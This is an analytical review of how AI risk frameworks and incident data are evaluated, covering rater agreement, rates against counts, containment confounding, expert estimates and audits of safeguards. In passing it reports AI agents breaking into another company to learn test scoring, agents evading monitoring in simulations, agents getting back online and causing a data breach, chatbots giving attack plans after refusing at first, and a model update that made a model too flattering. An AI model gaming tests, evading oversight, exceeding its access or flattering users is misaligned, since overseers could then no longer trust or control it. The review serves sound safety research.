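*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches a new AI product with past incidents that could hold lessons for it. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which of two incidents was more relevant. On 50 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with a researcher 86% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.71). A second researcher verified the first one's answers, so the result is little evidence of whether two people working separately would agree.

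Agreement also looks higher when reviewers see an answer before giving their own. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose insurance for damage caused by AI agents, priced from a record of each agent's actions. Experts reviewed 300 of the team's loss labels and accepted 295 unchanged. They would probably have disagreed more if they had written their own labels first.

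In Ansari's study, the second rater agreed with five of seven ratings. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

Some disagreement comes from the definitions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. They also list as an open question whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

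### Why incident counts are not rates

Suppose a database lists 10 incidents involving an AI system in one year and 30 in the next, while the number of deployments grows from 1,000 to 10,000. Reports have tripled, but the rate per deployment has fallen from 1% to 0.3%. These rates are comparable only if the database recorded the same share of incidents each year. If it recorded every incident in the first year and one in ten in the second, the true rate rose from 1% to 3%.

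Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow methods that health officials use to track disease with incomplete data. They correct incident counts for late reports, divide them by a measure of use and allow for media attention. They then place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare and under control.

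Driverless cars offer an unusual chance to check this method, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's records with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and listed 75 incidents over more than a decade. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation only to 0.20. The phases assigned to each month from the two sources matched 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06).

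Some of this mismatch was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the 85 months compared, while the state recorded at least one collision every month.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The incident count had stayed flat. The rate per million miles appeared to fall, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase and treat the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports themselves and identified the arrival of Waymo and Cruise on California's roads and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. An independent panel would have been more convincing, since they had already analysed the state's records. These events also changed how many cars were on the road, which is different from changing how dangerous each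 car was.

Most AI systems have no public measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of stars eight popular tools had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site. AI companies have better figures. OpenAI's review of its own agents, which recorded the Medicare breach, covered billions of runs. A company could publish such totals alongside its incidents.

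### Why the most capable models can look harmless

Developers usually put the tightest controls on their most capable models, a problem that good denominators don't solve. In the invented figures below, a strong model is twice as likely as a weak one to cause an incident under the same containment.

| Containment | Strong models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 18 incidents in 9,000 deployments (0.2%) | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
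| Loose | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | 180 in 9,000 (2%) |
| All deployments | 58 in 10,000 (0.58%) | 181 in 10,000 (1.81%) |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that weak models are three times as dangerous as strong ones, and might recommend loosening the controls on the strong ones. Comparing models under the same containment avoids this mistake, but it only works if the data include some strong models that are loosely contained. Otherwise, the analyst can't separate the effect of capability from that of containment.

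Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, describe a similar difficulty with automation. Companies may test their most automated systems hardest, which would hide some of the danger. They divide expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average harm

More automation raises the middle term, because people have less opportunity to stop a mistake. Srivastava and Sah set out how to test this but leave the study to future work. It would need:

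- more than 500 incidents from several fields, including at least 75 from systems with little automation
- experts to code the level of automation, with a kappa above 0.75
- a measure of each loss
- the number of deployments from which the incidents came.

By one calculation, 75 low-automation cases would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. A study of containment would need a similar minimum number of cases in which capable models were under loose controls. Developers try to avoid creating such cases, so researchers would have to rely heavily on accidents, thefts and open-weight releases.

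Rules can also create useful comparisons. If a law requires human review above a certain transaction value, researchers can compare cases just above and below that value. If places adopt a rule at different times, researchers can compare the changes in each place, much as Mosk's study of Project Glasswing compared firms with and without access.

Srivastava and Sah also suggest calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. For a ratio of rates RR, the minimum strength is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). In the table, weak models have 3.1 times the incident rate of strong ones, so a hidden factor would have to be at least 5.7 times as common among weak models and multiply the incident rate by at least 5.7. Loose containment is well above both minimums, as it is nine times as common among weak models and multiplies the incident rate by 20.

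### Explaining past incidents is not prediction

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,200 past incidents to define 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, then builds a risk score on those groups. The team derived the groups from these incidents, so the incidents fit them. The score also uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show how uncertain the result is, but it adds no evidence about harm. The paper's outline has no section on testing the scores against later incidents.

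To test whether CORTEX predicts incidents, someone would have to fix its groups and scoring rules on a set date, score systems already in use, and count incidents per deployment over the next two years. The score would have been predictive if systems with high scores had more incidents per deployment than those with low scores.

Srivastava and Sah's main example is also retrospective. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that such a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and infer a 98% chance of failure. With a maximum loss of $600 million, the same calculation gives 81%. One loss can't determine three unknown quantities, so the case illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

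Tang and colleagues trained their tool on products and incidents up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o chose the tool's suggestions over those of a simpler text-matching method 85% of the time, about the same as on earlier products. But GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels. The comparison was based on whether an incident seemed relevant to a product, so it doesn't show whether the product went on to cause harm.

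Xu and colleagues checked their score against 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents. Given one dangerous run and one safe one, the score ranked the dangerous run higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A machine-learning model that is harder to interpret did so 68% of the time. The score alone would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop an agent.

Simulations let researchers study disasters without causing them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test with 400 simulated cases, each combining a misaligned motive, a dangerous ability and a way to evade monitoring. The cases are 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 400 unrelated cases would. The test also measures how an agent behaves in a sandbox, and researchers would still have to show that it behaves similarly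 outside.

### Expert estimates

Researchers ask experts for estimates when there are few past attacks to study. Barrett, Murray and colleagues' 2025 study of cyberattacks used a Delphi procedure, in which experts make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. The nine panellists estimated how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each quantity in the risk model.

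The panellists disagreed most about attackers, attempts and damage, and such disagreement can make estimates of total harm vary widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel estimates a 10% to 30% chance that an attempt succeeds, 1,000 to 50,000 attempts, and $10,000 to $200,000 in damage per success. Total harm could then range from $1 million to $3 billion, a 3,000-fold difference. The chance of success accounts for a factor of 3 in that difference, and it is the only one of the three estimates that testing the model could narrow much.

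A panel can also agree and be wrong. To check for this, researchers can include questions they already know the answers to and give more weight to experts who do well on them. They can also combine several kinds of evidence. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* draws on case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Its model has six parameters, starting with the number of people with the means and intent to attack and ending with the number who might die.

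Experts can estimate the probability of a scenario only if someone thinks to ask them about it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central weakness of current risk analysis is its inability to list the possible large-scale harms whose probabilities need estimating. For example, a panel in 2025 could easily have overlooked the possibility of agents breaking into another company to learn how a test is scored.

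In a sensitivity analysis, researchers change one or more inputs at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. This can show which estimates deserve more work. In the cyber harm estimate, for example, vetted access stays under the $1 billion limit only if the true exposure multipliers are less than 3.2 times the assumed ones. Xu and colleagues removed each part of their score in turn and found that the score depended most on whether an agent's action could be undone.

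Abraham and colleagues varied several settings in their deepfake analysis, including how quickly old tools fall out of use. In every version, incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level. Their six-phase scheme classes the period since then as "mitigated", but they call it "unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the risk. Every version used GitHub stars as a proxy for use, so an error in that proxy could affect all the results.

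### The Belfer Center's predictions

Publishing predictions before an event leaves less room to adjust a framework afterward. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Casper, Kamachee and two co-authors, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur, covering cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major event by the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53, and expects the model involved to be either open-weight or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

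This prediction affects how much weight frameworks should give to access. An attack with an open-weight model well behind the frontier would suggest that watching only the most capable models is a mistake. An attack through a well-protected closed model would count against the prediction, but people may be tempted to call the safeguards poor because they failed. For a fair test, an independent group would have to rate the main models' safeguards now and leave the ratings unchanged until an attack occurs.

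Casper also said that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Whether one already matches Mythos 5 depends on the test. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short at turning them into attacks. A forecast like this needs a named test and a passing score so that others can check it.

Even if all nine predictions came true, the evidence would come from a single attack, and several might come true for the same reason. The predictions also describe how an attack would happen rather than how often attacks will happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers more outcomes, including smaller AI harm events and losses from cybercrime. It collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).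 The developers of a risk score could convert their scores into probabilities, join such an exercise and learn whether they forecast better than people without the score.

### Testing the controls

Safeguards can be tested before an attack happens. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, published in November 2026. Four leading chatbots refused to help at first, but each gave investigators a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism.

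Both results are good evidence that refusals are unreliable, but weaker evidence about harm, because Tech Against Terrorism's test does not measure whether a person could act on the answers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes, without measurements, that vetting cuts low-skilled criminals' access to 1%. An auditor could test a company's identity checks by submitting false applications, with the agreement of its leaders but without telling the staff who review them. If the company rejected all of the first 100, the true admission rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 rejections in a row.

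The false applications should range from forged IDs, which a petty criminal might use, to convincing shell companies, which a foreign intelligence service might set up. Auditors would also need to try taking over approved accounts, since an attacker who does so avoids the identity check. They should also count the honest applicants the company turns away, because the company could otherwise get a perfect result by rejecting everyone.

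Response exercises test how quickly people act. The organisers simulate an escape or a theft, then record when a monitor sends an alert, when someone reads it, when someone stops the model and when the company warns those affected. A delay of a few minutes can matter. For example, if Knight Capital's losses built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

OpenAI's two incidents revealed delays that an exercise might have exposed earlier. Its agents were back on the internet for 11 days before the company began investigating, and it didn't tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach until at least 29 days after recording the breach.

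An exercise could compare such delays with legal deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some exercises should therefore begin with a call from an outsider instead of an alarm.

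### Whether frameworks improve decisions

A reliable score and strong controls don't guarantee better decisions. Tang and colleagues asked 21 people, all with some AI experience, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks. The participants then used the tool, revised their plans, and rated the new plans higher on all 11 measures, including quality and confidence.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the task. People also tend to think well of work they have just revised. A stronger test would randomly assign half the participants to use the tool and half to use a plain list of incidents, then have judges rate the plans without knowing which each participant had used.

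Researchers could test release frameworks in much the same way. They could give reviewers the evidence that OpenAI had before it released the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, disguised and mixed with evidence about updates that caused no trouble. Half the reviewers would use a framework and half would use their own judgement. The researchers would count how many bad updates each group stopped and how many harmless ones it delayed.

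### Which frameworks have faced which tests

The table lists published tests. "None" means that no result is available, and the framework might still do well if someone tested it.

| Framework | Same score from different assessors | Score predicts harm | Controls work | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | None | None | Some tests of safeguards | None |
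| EU and California compute thresholds | None | Compute tracks general ability; no test against harm | None | None |
| ECAR | None | None | None | None |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | OpenAI's and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 both met the trigger | None | None; multipliers assumed | None |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework | None | None | None; GLM-5.3 is an example | None |
| Toh and Jain's access tiers | None | None | None | None |
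| Muhammad and colleagues' CORTEX | None | Past incidents only | None | None |
| Srivastava and Sah's formula | None | Study designed but not run | None | None |
| Xu and colleagues' insurance score | Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels | Somewhat better than chance on recorded runs | Calculated losses only | None |
| Tang and colleagues' RiskLens | 86% agreement between a person and a model | None; relevance only | Not applicable | 21 people, no control group |

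Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real trial for the last column, though it did not compare limited access with a general release.

The gaps matter most for the four companies, because their frameworks already govern releases. Agreement between assessors would be the easiest to test. A company could give two teams the same confidential results for one model and ask each to judge independently whether the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research would be a good place to start, since the company says that judgments about it are becoming more subjective.
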